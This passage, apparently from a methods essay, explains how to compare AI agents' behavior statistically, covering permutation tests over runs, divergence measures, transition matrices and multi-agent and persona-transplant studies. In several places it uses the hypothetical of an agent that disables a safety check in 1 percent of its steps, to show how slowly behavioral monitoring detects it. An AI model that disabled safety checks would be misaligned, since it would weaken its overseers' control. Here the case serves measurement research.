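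Finally, before seeing any results, the researcher should write down the ethogram, the main measure, the number of runs and the rules for excluding runs. If there is no real effect, a study with twenty independent measures has a 64 percent chance that at least one reaches the usual 5 percent significance level. Pilot runs are a good way to choose the measures, as long as the final analysis excludes those runs.

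### Why the sample is the run

A run of 200 steps does not provide 200 independent observations. An agent that finds a convenient test command early may use it throughout the run, while another agent with the same prompt may never find it.

Suppose an agent spends an average of 30 percent of its steps on tests, and this share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A researcher records five runs of 200 steps under each of two prompts and finds a difference of 6 points. If all 1,000 steps per prompt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, and the result would look convincing. Because the share varies between runs, the standard error is actually 6.6 points, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The 1,000 steps contain about as much information as 95 independent ones.

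Making each run ten times longer reduces the standard error only from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Ten runs of 100 steps, which take about as much compute as five runs of 200, reduce it to 4.9.

The same mistake can happen with repeated tests of one agent. After the thirty-hour runs on the island, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique, throwing a rock hard enough to create new blocks, from Agent 2's memory files. In one-hour tests, the agent then built an average of two five-block towers, down from six. Cloos and colleagues ran five such tests, but they note that all five repeat one memory history and so are not independent histories. The tests are good evidence about Agent 2's memory but count as only one case when generalizing to other agents.

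When agents interact, even a whole agent can't be treated as an independent observation, because its behavior depends on the others, so fifty agents sharing one world count as a single observation of that society.

### Permuting whole runs

A permutation test asks how large a difference would appear if the prompts had no effect. It works as follows:

1. Calculate each behavior's share of the steps in every run, and average these shares over the runs under each prompt.
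2. Measure the distance between the two averages, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
3. Reassign whole runs to the two prompts in every possible way, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculate the distance each time.
4. Count the assignments, including the real one, that give a distance at least as large as the real distance. Their share of all assignments is the p-value.

Averaging over runs keeps a run of 900 steps from counting nine times as much as a run of 100.

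Suppose tests take up 20, 25 and 30 percent of steps in three runs under one prompt, and 50, 55 and 60 percent in three runs under another. The two groups don't overlap. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them give a difference as large as the observed one: the actual division and the same division with the prompts swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is the smallest possible with three runs per prompt.

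The mirror image always counts because the distance is symmetric. With n runs per prompt, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/C(2n, n).

| Runs per prompt | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

These are the minimum numbers of runs that make a significant result possible. Detecting a modest effect reliably usually takes more. When there are too many assignments to list, a random sample is enough. *Beyond bold versus shy*, a zebrafish study, sampled 10,000 assignments.

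If the runs cover several tasks, the researcher should shuffle the prompt labels only within each task. Otherwise some shuffled groups will contain more bug fixes and others more research questions, and differences between tasks will hide differences between prompts. With six tasks and one run per prompt on each, there are 2⁶ = 64 assignments and the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. A second run per prompt on each task raises the number of assignments to 46,656.

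The unit to reassign also depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to adopt one exact prompt can reassign individual runs. A researcher making a claim about careful personas in general should reassign wordings, keeping all runs of the same wording together. With four careful wordings, four neutral ones and ten runs of each, there are 80 runs but only 70 ways to assign the wordings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.029.

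### The divergence between identical prompts

An estimated divergence is almost never zero, even when both samples come from the same source, because it counts every chance difference as positive.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model*, work out the size of this effect. When two samples of m and n independent labels come from the same distribution, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in nats is approximately

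JS ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ are the measured shares of behavior i and pᵢ is its true share. The average value of (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/m + 1/n). Dividing by pᵢ and adding up over K behaviors gives (K − 1)(1/m + 1/n). With n labels in each sample, this leads to the expected divergence used earlier to compare coarse and fine ethograms, here in nats instead of bits:

(K − 1) / (4n) nats.

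With 46 behaviors and 200 labels per prompt, this is 45/800, or about 0.06 nats (0.08 bits). About 5 percent of comparisons between identical prompts would exceed 0.077 nats.

These figures are rough because 200 labels spread over 46 behaviors average only 4.3 per behavior. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected observations per category, and suggest using permutation tests or merging categories when there are fewer. In their simulations with 200 labels per sample, a test at the 5 percent level gave false alarms about 4.3 percent of the time with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and up to 7.1 percent with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon test was less sensitive, detecting a real difference in 27 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the Kullback–Leibler test.

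More data reduces the bias, but not always as fast as the formula implies. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann, 2015) examines word frequencies, where new rare words keep appearing as a sample grows. If the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/r², four times as much data only halves the bias, whereas the formula predicts that it falls to a quarter. The same problem can arise with agents when the ethogram is open-ended or when each whole sequence of actions counts as one behavior. Gerlach and colleagues found that a divergence of order 2, which gives common words more weight, avoids the slow decline.

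A permutation test on runs accounts for all of these problems. The shuffled groups contain the same runs, with the same rare behaviors and the same dependence between steps, so the distances between them are inflated too. If the prompts have no effect, the distance under the real assignment comes from the same distribution as the shuffled distances.

Shuffling single steps would make the baseline too low. Suppose the 200 labels under each prompt come in bouts and carry as much information as 100 independent labels. Two identical prompts would then show an average divergence of about 0.11 nats. A researcher who measured 0.10 nats and shuffled single steps would compare it with a baseline of about 0.06 and report an effect. If the researcher shuffled whole runs instead, the baseline would be near 0.11 and they would report no effect.

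A small p-value doesn't mean a large difference, so it helps to have some sense of what a given divergence amounts to. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, calculate how many independent observations are enough to identify which of two known distributions produced them. For a divergence of d bits and an error rate of ε, the number is

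ln(1/ε) / (d ln 2).

The agent that swapped reading for editing has a divergence of 0.37 bits, and twelve steps are enough to detect it with an error rate of 5 percent. The agent that began to disable a safety check in 1 percent of its steps has a divergence of only 0.005 bits, and detecting it at the same error rate takes 865 steps. Real steps depend on one another, so an observer would generally need more.

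### Testing many transitions

After finding an overall difference, a researcher will want to know which behaviors or transitions changed. Testing each transition separately produces some false findings, just as calculating many residuals does.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 100 transitions between ten behaviors, each p-value has to be at most 0.0005, and a permutation test needs at least eight runs per prompt to reach that. For the 2,116 transitions between 46 behaviors, it needs at least ten runs per prompt. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it only limits the expected share of false findings among the transitions reported as different.

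Another option is to test all transitions together. *Analysis of behavioral flow resolves latent phenotypes* (von Ziegler, Roessler and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 mice exposed to chronic social stress with 29 controls. Software sorted their movements into 70 behaviors. Of the 4,830 possible transitions between different behaviors, 1,753 occurred, and none of these differed significantly between the groups after correction for multiple testing. The researchers then added up the absolute differences between the groups' average transitions to get a single distance, and recalculated it after shuffling whole animals between the groups. The real distance was at the 99.9th percentile of the shuffled distances.

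That percentile corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. The published value, 5 × 10⁻⁹, comes from assuming that the shuffled distances follow a normal distribution, even far beyond the range of the shuffles. The evidence for a difference is strong with either value.

The researchers also randomly split the control mice into two groups, and did the same with the stressed mice. The test showed no difference between the two groups in either case. Anyone comparing prompts can run the same check by randomly splitting the runs from a single prompt into two groups.

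A combined distance can't show which transitions changed. A permutation test can also identify them if the researcher records the largest standardized difference among all transitions in each shuffle. Any observed difference that exceeds 95 percent of these maximums is significant after correcting for the number of transitions. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method doesn't require more runs just because the ethogram has more categories, although it still misses small changes when there are many categories.

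### Tasks, models and harnesses

A prompt may make an agent test more on bug fixes and have no effect on research questions. A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect and how much it varies. For the share of steps spent on tests, it could be

log-odds of testing = β₀ + β₁ × prompt + harness + task + (task × prompt) + run,

where "prompt" is 1 for the careful persona and 0 for the neutral text, and the log-odds of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The coefficient β₁ is the average effect of the persona. The task term allows some tasks to involve more testing than others, and the task × prompt term allows the persona's effect to differ between tasks. The run term accounts for the similarity of steps within a run.

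The statistical model treats tasks and runs as random samples from larger populations, so it can estimate how the persona would work on tasks outside the experiment. Experiments usually include too few harnesses to treat them the same way. With two or three, it's better to estimate a separate value for each and limit the conclusion to those harnesses.

Log-odds are useful for comparing a prompt's effect across harnesses with very different baseline rates. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's rate of using a built-in editing tool was 37 percent in a generic harness and 92 percent in Claude Code. A prompt that added 1 to the log-odds in both would raise the rates to 61 and 97 percent. In percentage points, the prompt would seem to work much better in the generic harness, mostly because the rate in Claude Code was already close to 100 percent.

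The number of tasks limits precision, as the number of runs does. If a persona's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the average over eight tasks estimates the effect on tasks in general with a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many runs each task gets.

A comparison should also vary models and harnesses independently. On the island, Cloos and colleagues ran Claude models in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. The narrower range of the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents could therefore come from either the model or the harness. Also running each model in a common harness would help separate their effects.

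### Fifty agents, ten times

In a study from November 2026, Alisch and colleagues ran a world of fifty agents ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 700 hours in total. Each agent ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and had a fixed persona in its system prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and the harness woke them after 30 minutes without activity. The researchers did not fix random seeds, so the runs differed only through the model's random choices and their effect on the timing of turns.

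In every world, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. The researchers checked 37 properties of the worlds, such as network density, and classed 32 as stable. Their criterion is lenient, since a property counts as stable if its standard deviation across worlds is less than 71 percent of its mean. Most were well below that limit, with a median of 17 percent.

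The same 23 pairs of agents stayed in contact for at least seven consecutive hours in four or more of the ten worlds. About 12 pairs would have done so if each agent had kept its number of lasting partners but the partners had been chosen at random. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random sets of five worlds, they could no longer detect the excess. Five runs per condition can produce a small p-value, but they would have been too few to detect this effect.

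An effect seen in one run can also disappear over more runs. In a single world built on Llama 4 Scout, pairs that expressed strong and similar emotions at first contact formed lasting ties at 1.39 times the usual rate. Over ten Llama worlds, the average was 1.04 times, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

They also sorted every tool call into a category, such as reading, writing to memory or ending the turn, and built a transition matrix of the agents' actions. They calculated it for all ten worlds together and for each world separately, to show how much each common transition varies between repetitions. They made similar matrices for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.5-Air. The GLM agents used every part of the harness, while the Gemini agents engaged with the world only superficially.

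Each of those three matrices comes from a single world, so we can't tell how much it would change in a second world. A permutation test comparing one world with the ten reference worlds has only eleven possible assignments, so its p-value can't fall below 0.09. Large contrasts between models may well be real, but small ones in these matrices are weak evidence of a difference.

### Transplanting a persona or a memory

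Alisch and colleagues then asked whether an agent's behavior depends more on its persona or on its accumulated memory. In a separate world, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They copied saved agents and swapped either the persona or the memory between this agent and twenty ordinary ones.

The copies completed 40 questionnaire tasks outside the running world, producing 105 scores. The researchers measured each copy's distance from the center of the ordinary agents' scores, scaled so that the authoritarian agent's greatest distance was 1.

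| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The researchers' summary is that both transplants moved the recipient about 60 percent of the way toward the donor. Measured from the ordinary agents' average to the authoritarian agent's average, the persona moved the recipient 53 percent of the way and the memory moved it 59 percent. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.02). The analysis averages each pair's results over ten saved points in time and treats the pair as one observation, so that repeated tests of the same agents are not counted as independent.

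The two percentages add up to more than 100, so they aren't separate shares of the whole difference. The memory also carries traces of the persona, because the authoritarian agent wrote it. Distance from a center doesn't indicate direction, so a copy could score 0.6 by becoming unusual in some other way. That is unlikely here, because a two-dimensional map of the scores places the altered copies between the ordinary agents and the donor.

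Questionnaires only measure how agents answer a test, so the researchers also restarted the world to observe live behavior. In one 24-hour restart, an ordinary agent kept its persona but carried the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history. In another, they did the reverse. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting before the restarts. The ordinary agent took 49 actions when left unchanged and none with the authoritarian agent's memory and history. The authoritarian agent took no actions when left unchanged and four with the ordinary agent's memory and history. Live behavior depended more on the transplanted memory and history than on the persona, but a long record of inaction may prompt a model to remain inactive regardless of which agent produced it.

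Transplanting memory and history between two active agents is more informative. One agent sent 53 directed messages with its own memory and history and 1,148 with the other's. The researchers combined the live results into an index for each measure, where 0 means the recipient behaved as it would have without the transplant and 1 means it behaved like the donor.

| Live measure | Memory and conversation history | Persona |
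|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reads per hour | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of messages sent privately | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Traits expressed in text | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Wording of reasoning before actions | 0.59 | −0.9 |

Transplanting either the persona or the memory and history changed how active an agent was, but only the memory and history changed which channel it used and how it reasoned. Combining all these measures into a single distance would have hidden this difference. It also doesn't appear in the questionnaire results, where persona and memory had nearly equal effects.

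The live evidence is much more limited, however: four transplants of memory and conversation history and two of personas, involving two pairs of agents in one world. It also isn't a direct check on the questionnaires, because the live transplants moved the conversation history along with the memory.

The questionnaire experiment has twenty recipients but only one donor. Adding recipients makes the estimate for that donor more precise, but it can't show what would happen with a different donor. The authoritarian agent was also extreme, about 14 standard deviations outside the range of the ordinary agents. A milder persona might have less influence than memory, and a persona might have more influence than memory if the donor had few distinctive memories.

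### The island without the curious persona

Cloos and colleagues made a simpler comparison, between their thirteen main runs and five runs that used a shorter system prompt and no persona file. The original system prompt gives the agent a name, calls it "a being living in your world" and explains how to use its memory. The shorter one tells the agent only where its workspace is, that the workspace persists, and how to fetch the instructions for acting in the world.

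The range of activities didn't clearly differ, which is some evidence that the agents don't need a description of a curious character to build towers and lay patterns. The researchers report no statistical test, though.

With eighteen runs split into groups of thirteen and five, a test has a good chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it is about one and a half times the standard deviation between agents with the same prompt. A persona could therefore have a substantial effect that the test misses. The number of possible assignments is not a limitation, because the runs can be split this way in 8,568 ways. Since the groups are unequal, no assignment has a mirror image, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

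The two changes also happened together. Removing the persona might have narrowed the agents' activities while shortening the system prompt widened them, leaving no net difference. Two more groups of runs, one that removes only the persona file and one that shortens only the system prompt, would separate these effects. Replacing the removed text with neutral text of equal length would show whether length mattered.

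Both conditions also retained some encouragement to explore. The memory file's template suggests recording hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them. An agent that reads this at the start of every session has a reason to experiment, whether or not another file describes it as curious. The harness also still prompted the agent to continue doing whatever it wanted each time it paused.

Cloos and colleagues have already labeled activity timelines for all eighteen runs. Without running another agent, a researcher could calculate a time budget for each one, measure the divergence between the two groups, and compare it with the divergence under each of the 8,568 possible group assignments. The same comparison would work for transitions between activities and for diversity at orders 1 and 2, which could reveal a change in how the agents spent their thirty hours even if their list of activities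 stayed the same.

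## What these measures add to a divergence between behavior distributions

Three coding agents might each spend a third of their steps reading, a third editing and a third testing, and differ only in what they tend to do after each step.

| Probability that the next step is | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same behavior again | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| One place forward in the cycle read, edit, test, read | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
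| One place backward in the cycle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Agent A usually cycles through reading, editing, and testing, in that order. Agent B usually goes through the same cycle in reverse, and Agent C usually repeats its current action.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps for each behavior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hill number at any order | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Transition entropy, bits | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
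| Irreversibility, bits per step | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Mean bout length, steps | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Edits followed directly by a test | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The divergence between any two of the time budgets is zero, so the diversity between agents, which is the same quantity on another scale, also shows no difference. Transition entropy uses the order of steps, but it is the same for all three agents because each one's next step has probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in some arrangement. Irreversibility separates Agent C from the other two but not A from B, since both keep to one direction. Only the matrices show that B reversed the order, and the bout lengths show that C became more persistent.

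The last row is the one a developer might care about, because an agent that tests after 80 percent of its edits will immediately catch many more of its mistakes than one that tests after 10 percent. By that standard B and C are equally bad, although they differ from each other as much as either differs from A.

### A divergence over whole trajectories

Anyone who prefers a single number can object that the example uses the wrong divergence, because a time budget discards the order of behaviors. They could instead treat each whole trajectory as one outcome and measure the divergence between the two agents' distributions over trajectories.

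For Markov chains, the calculation is short. Let P and Q be two agents' transition matrices, and π and ρ their time budgets. The probability that the first agent produces the steps x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is π(x₁) times the probability of each transition in turn. The logarithm of the ratio between the two agents' probabilities is therefore a sum:

log₂[π(x₁)/ρ(x₁)] + Σₜ log₂[P(xₜ₋₁, xₜ)/Q(xₜ₋₁, xₜ)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of this sum over the first agent's trajectories. The first term averages to KL(π‖ρ). Each later term depends only on the previous step, and the first agent's previous step is behavior i with probability πᵢ, so every later term has the same average:

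r = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ).

A trajectory of n steps has n − 1 transitions, so the total is

KL(π‖ρ) + (n − 1)r.

Dividing by n and letting the trajectory grow gives r, the divergence rate, in bits per step. *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space* (2018) uses the same two steps, the chain rule for the divergence and then the Markov property. *Synwalk* (2021) credits the general formula to a 2004 theorem by Rached and colleagues, which requires that each behavior can eventually lead to every other. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013) adds that Q may have a zero only where P does. Otherwise the rate is infinite, as with the ordinary divergence.

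For Agents A and B, every row of the matrix gives

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) = 2.4 − 0.3 + 0 = 2.1 bits.

The other pairs also give 2.1 bits in either direction. B is A played backward, so A's irreversibility has the same value. An observer watching Agent A can expect each transition to multiply the odds for A over B by about 4.3, so five transitions typically give odds of about 1,400 to 1. Over 200 steps, the divergence between the trajectories is 418 bits, while the divergence between the time budgets is still zero.

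If an agent's steps are independent, each row of its matrix equals its time budget, and the divergence rate reduces to the baseline measure, the ordinary divergence between budgets. The baseline is therefore the right measure when order carries no information.

When steps depend on one another, the baseline can also be too large. Suppose one agent stops reading with probability 0.05 at each step and stops editing with probability 0.10, and another has these probabilities reversed. The first reads two thirds of the time and the second one third. The divergence between their budgets is 0.33 bits, but the divergence rate is only 0.026 bits per step, because most steps continue a long bout and provide little evidence of which agent is acting. Treating 0.33 bits as the evidence in each step would underestimate the number of steps needed to tell the agents apart by a factor of about thirteen.

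### The case that a divergence is enough

The divergence over whole trajectories covers far more than the transitions in a matrix. The chain rule holds for any process, as long as each term compares the next step given everything that came before. *A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation* (2017) defines the rate for stationary processes whether or not they are Markov, so it can be used even when behavior depends on the distant past. The divergence also applies when behavior drifts, though there may then be no constant rate. In the earlier example, one agent's exploring fell from 80 to 20 percent of its steps halfway through a run, while another's stayed at 50 percent. Over 200 independent steps, their trajectories diverge by 56 bits.

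Time budgets, Hill numbers, transition matrices, bout lengths and change points are all calculated from the trajectory, so two prompts that produce the same distribution of trajectories must also produce the same distribution of each measure. A divergence of zero would therefore rule out all the differences described so far, and many that nobody has thought to measure.

Choosing a single number in advance also keeps a researcher from trying many measures and reporting only the one that worked. A single number can be more sensitive than separate measures, too. In the mouse study by von Ziegler and colleagues, a distance that combined all transitions distinguished stressed mice from controls when no single transition did.

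A more practical version of the argument is also possible: shares and order usually change together, so even the crude divergence between time budgets would detect that something had changed. Some animal data support this. In *Behavioral signature of trihexyphenidyl in the TOR1A (DYT1) knockin mouse model*, Abdal Qader, Donsante and colleagues (2025) studied mice with a mutation that causes a movement disorder in people. They had good reason to expect a change in order alone, because the mutation affects the striatum, a brain region that helps to organize sequences of actions, yet the mice move almost normally. Software divided the behavior of 17 mice into 44 short recurring movements. The researchers then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between transition matrices and tested it by shuffling the labels of whole sessions. The mutation changed neither the frequencies nor the transitions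 detectably, while a drug for the disorder changed both. With ten mutants and seven controls, the researchers could have missed a subtle change in order, but in this experiment comparing transitions detected no change that comparing frequencies had missed.

The seemingly stronger support from *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* (Ritter, Shipley and colleagues, 2025) is limited because its measure of a behavior's role in the network of transitions would be expected to follow the behavior's frequency. The researchers recorded 20 mice alone and in pairs and sorted their behavior into 32 kinds of movement. Eight became more or less frequent when the mice were in pairs. Five of those eight also changed their role in the network, and none of the other 24 did. The researchers measured this role by eigenvector centrality, which in its usual form ranks a behavior highly if high-ranking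 behaviors often lead to it. When the transition probabilities out of each behavior add up to 1, as they did here, that score is proportional to how often a Markov chain visits the behavior in the long run.

### Estimating it, locating it and using it

The argument from whole trajectories is mathematically correct, but nobody knows the distribution of whole trajectories. With ten behaviors there are a million possible sequences of six steps, and a run of 200 steps will almost never occur twice. If every recorded trajectory is unique, the estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence between two prompts is exactly 1 bit, its maximum, even if the prompts are identical.

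To get a usable estimate, the researcher must make an assumption about how trajectories are built. For ten behaviors, assuming a first-order Markov chain reduces the problem to estimating 90 probabilities. But these probabilities make up a transition matrix, one of the measures the divergence was supposed to make unnecessary. This approach also requires more data than a time budget, because with ten behaviors the estimate's upward bias is about ten times as large as it is for a time budget.

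Gomez-Marin, Stephens and Brown (2016), in *Hierarchical compression of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotion reveals phenotypic differences*, had the same difficulty with worms. They described crawling as a sequence of postures drawn from a set of 90, and compared worms on food, off food and moving toward an attractive smell. In 15-minute recordings of 115 worms, they found 1.02 million different sequences of up to ten postures. Only 0.2 percent of these differed significantly in frequency between conditions. They then used a compression algorithm to select 3,014 sequences that were both long and often repeated, and 30 percent of those differed.

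The exhaustive search still found more differences in total, roughly 2,000 against 900. Taking only the most frequent sequences was even more efficient than the selection, but it dropped rare movements such as a reversal followed by a turn, one of the worm's best-known maneuvers. A researcher comparing prompts must also choose which parts of the trajectory to test with limited data.

Even a perfectly estimated divergence of 2.1 bits per step wouldn't show whether a new prompt had turned Agent A into Agent B or Agent C. Splitting the divergence into contributions from each transition, πᵢPᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ), does locate the change. For both B and C, each of the three forward moves contributes 0.8 bits. The other contributions, −0.1 bits each, come from the three backward moves for B and from the three repeats for C. This split requires comparing the two matrices cell by cell, which is the same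 work that the ethological approach recommends.

The total divergence is also hard to use. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between trajectories grows with every step, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence approaches its limit of 1 bit for almost any real difference if the runs are long enough. For Agents A and B, six steps are enough to identify the agent correctly 98 percent of the time, which already puts the divergence above 0.85 bits. An agent that disables a safety check in 1 percent of its steps diverges little from the original over six steps, but over several thousand steps its divergence would also be close to 1 bit. The rate per step avoids this problem, but few developers will know what to do about 2.1 bits per step. They can more easily fix a specific change, such as the agent now testing after one edit in ten instead of eight in ten.

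Transition probabilities and bout lengths can also be measured for a single agent, while a divergence requires two. A researcher can use them to test whether agents that test after most edits succeed more often, or whether a habit has weakened over five versions of a prompt. Using a divergence for either question would first require choosing a reference agent.

### What labeling loses

Ethological measures are also limited by their reliance on a labeler, which turns each step of text into a label, perhaps with some random errors. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that no such random mapping can increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. The proof sums over the ways of arriving at each label and applies the log-sum inequality to show that merging outcomes either reduces the divergence or leaves it unchanged.

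Labeling errors can hide more than half of the divergence between two prompts. The labeler described earlier catches 80 percent of testing steps and mislabels 10 percent of other steps as testing. If the true shares of testing steps are 30 and 20 percent, the divergence is 0.041 bits. The labeled shares are 31 and 24 percent, and their divergence is only 0.018 bits. The proof assumes that the labeler's error rates are the same under both prompts.

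A comparison of raw text can therefore detect differences that an ethogram misses, while in principle an ethogram can't detect any that are absent from the raw text. A classifier trained on transcripts might detect that one prompt makes an agent quote error messages in full, apologize, or open files in alphabetical order, even if the ethogram has no label for these behaviors. With two personas, it will pick up their voices first. The difference in voice is a real difference between the distributions of text, but it may have little to do with what the agent does. The skeptical and warm characters, for example, gave nearly the same advice. An ethogram is designed to leave out most of the voice, but it also leaves out anything else its author failed to list.

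### Evidence from 80 models

How much order and timing add in real agents is an empirical matter, and the best evidence so far comes from the September 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues. From 27,803 labeled trajectories by 80 models, they calculated 211 features of behavior: how often each of Act-ONOMY's ten actions occurs, which actions share a step, which follow which, and where in the run they fall. They first subtracted the average effect of each task and each harness. A feature then had to pass three filters:

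- Stability: when the researchers split a model's trajectories on one task into random halves, the two averages had to agree across models and tasks, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7.
- Consistency: models that scored high on one kind of task had to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- Discriminability: at least 10 percent of the feature's variance had to lie between models and not among trajectories of the same model. This share is the intraclass correlation, or ICC.

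Thirty-one features passed all three.

| Family | Features tested | Passed | Highest ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 12 | 7 | 0.28 |
| Transition | 103 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Stage of the run | 50 | 9 | 0.23 |
| Co-occurrence within a step | 46 | 1 | 0.33 |

Transition entropy separated the models best, with an ICC of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for the plain entropy of the time budget. As an ethologist would hope, the way an agent moves between behaviors seems to distinguish its underlying model better than the variety of its behaviors does.

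The transition results may partly reflect how common each action is, because Zhao and colleagues don't correct their transition probabilities for how common the second action is. If one model plans in 90 percent of its steps and another in 50 percent, and both order their actions at random, the probability of every transition into planning will be 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Of the 13 individual transitions that passed, six lead into planning and five into reasoning, and the overall shares of planning and reasoning also passed.

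A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated features, supports the same conclusion. It reduced the 31 features to two factors that explain 78 percent of the variance between models, and frequencies and transitions did not form separate factors. The first factor, which the researchers call planful, combines the share of planning with the transitions into planning. The second, deliberate, combines the share of reasoning with the transitions into reasoning.

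None of the 45 features that correct for chance passed. There is one for each pair of actions, and it measures how much more often the two share a step than their frequencies would predict. The only co-occurrence feature that passed is the number of different actions per step.

Timing did no better. The nine stage features that passed are all shares of an action within the first, middle or last third of a run. Three of them are the shares of reasoning in each third, which rise and fall with its overall share, so they mostly measure how much a model reasons, not when. Twenty other features measured timing more directly, through an action's average position in the run or the change in its share from the first third to the last, and none passed.

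Transition entropy may still be evidence that order helps separate the models, but it equals the plain entropy when order is random, so part of its success must come from step frequencies. It also comes out too low in short records, which makes a model that finishes its tasks in fewer steps look more predictable than it is. A direct check would be to shuffle the steps within each trajectory, recalculate every feature and apply the filters again. If a transition feature separates the models just as well after shuffling, its success does not depend on order.

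Order could still matter. The ten actions are broad, and both factors rest on categories that the labeling model found about twice as often as the human checker did. Random labeling errors also distort measures of order more than measures of frequency. The two factors are robust at least to the choice of tasks. Both reappeared in nearly the same form each time the researchers repeated the whole analysis with one of the 12 kinds of task left out.

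The study also tested 107 features of the agents' language, mostly the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns or negations, after removing code and file paths. 48 of them passed, and the share of words like "we" had an ICC of 0.49, higher than that of any behavioral feature. The ethogram therefore loses information that distinguishes models, though much of it concerns style.

An ICC of 0.36 means that nearly two thirds of the variance is between runs of the same model, so one run is weak evidence of which model produced it. Averaging ten runs per model would raise the share of variance between models to about 85 percent.

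### Models are not prompts

All of these results compare models. A system prompt usually comes with a harness, so when Zhao and colleagues subtract the average effect of each harness, they also remove much of the prompt's effect. A prompt might well change the order of an agent's actions more than their frequency. For example, an agent could follow the instruction "Check each change before you make the next one" by changing when it runs tests, without running more of them overall.

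*MTI* (Jeong, 2026), the other recent attempt to profile agents by their behavior, doesn't fill the gap. It used structured tests to measure four tendencies in ten small models, including compliance and resistance to stress. Each model ran with its default system prompt, and Jeong leaves the effect of custom prompts to later work. Among nine instruction-tuned models, following formatting constraints and giving up an opinion under pressure were uncorrelated (r = 0.002), so a single compliance score would have combined two unrelated habits. With only nine models, however, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of 0.6 in either direction.

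Models' descriptions of themselves are not a reliable substitute for measuring their behavior. Zhao and colleagues compared their factors, including four based on language, with the models' answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire. Planfulness should correlate with conscientiousness, and an energetic writing style with extraversion, but the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.07. The largest correlation among the matched pairs was 0.20 in magnitude, and its sign was the opposite of the one expected. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behavior at about 0.3. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores, which is enough to exclude a strong correlation for planfulness but not one of 0.3.

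Planfulness correlated with task success at 0.38. But newer models are more planful and presumably more capable for other reasons, so planning may not be what makes them succeed.

### Order without counts in animals

A treatment that changed the order of behaviors but not their frequencies would be convincing evidence that measuring order adds information. Sorigotto, de Quadros and Abrahao (2026) come close to showing this in *Alcohol or Stress Exposure During Late Adolescence Impairs Risk Assessment*. They gave adolescent mice four injections of saline, alcohol or a drug that mimics stress, then tested them as young adults in a box with a dark half and a brightly lit half. Before crossing, a mouse often stretches or puts its head out to inspect the lit half. They counted an inspection as "Go" if the mouse then entered the lit half and "NoGo" if it stayed back.

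The number of Go inspections did not differ between groups, but transitions from entering the dark side to a Go inspection became more common in the treated mice. The researchers conclude that alcohol and stress altered the structure of behavior, not just its frequency.

The counts also changed, though. NoGo inspections fell sharply in both treated groups, and the proportion of inspections that ended in entry rose in alcohol-treated mice of both sexes. The transition measure multiplies the frequency of the first behavior by the probability that the second follows, so it gives each transition's share of the whole sequence. If 10 of 100 transitions lead to a Go inspection and 20 of the others disappear, the Go share rises from 10 to 12.5 percent with no change in what the animal does before a Go inspection. The transition analysis also had more data than the counts because it pooled the sexes.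 The study shows that transitions can describe a change in more detail, but not that counts would have missed it.

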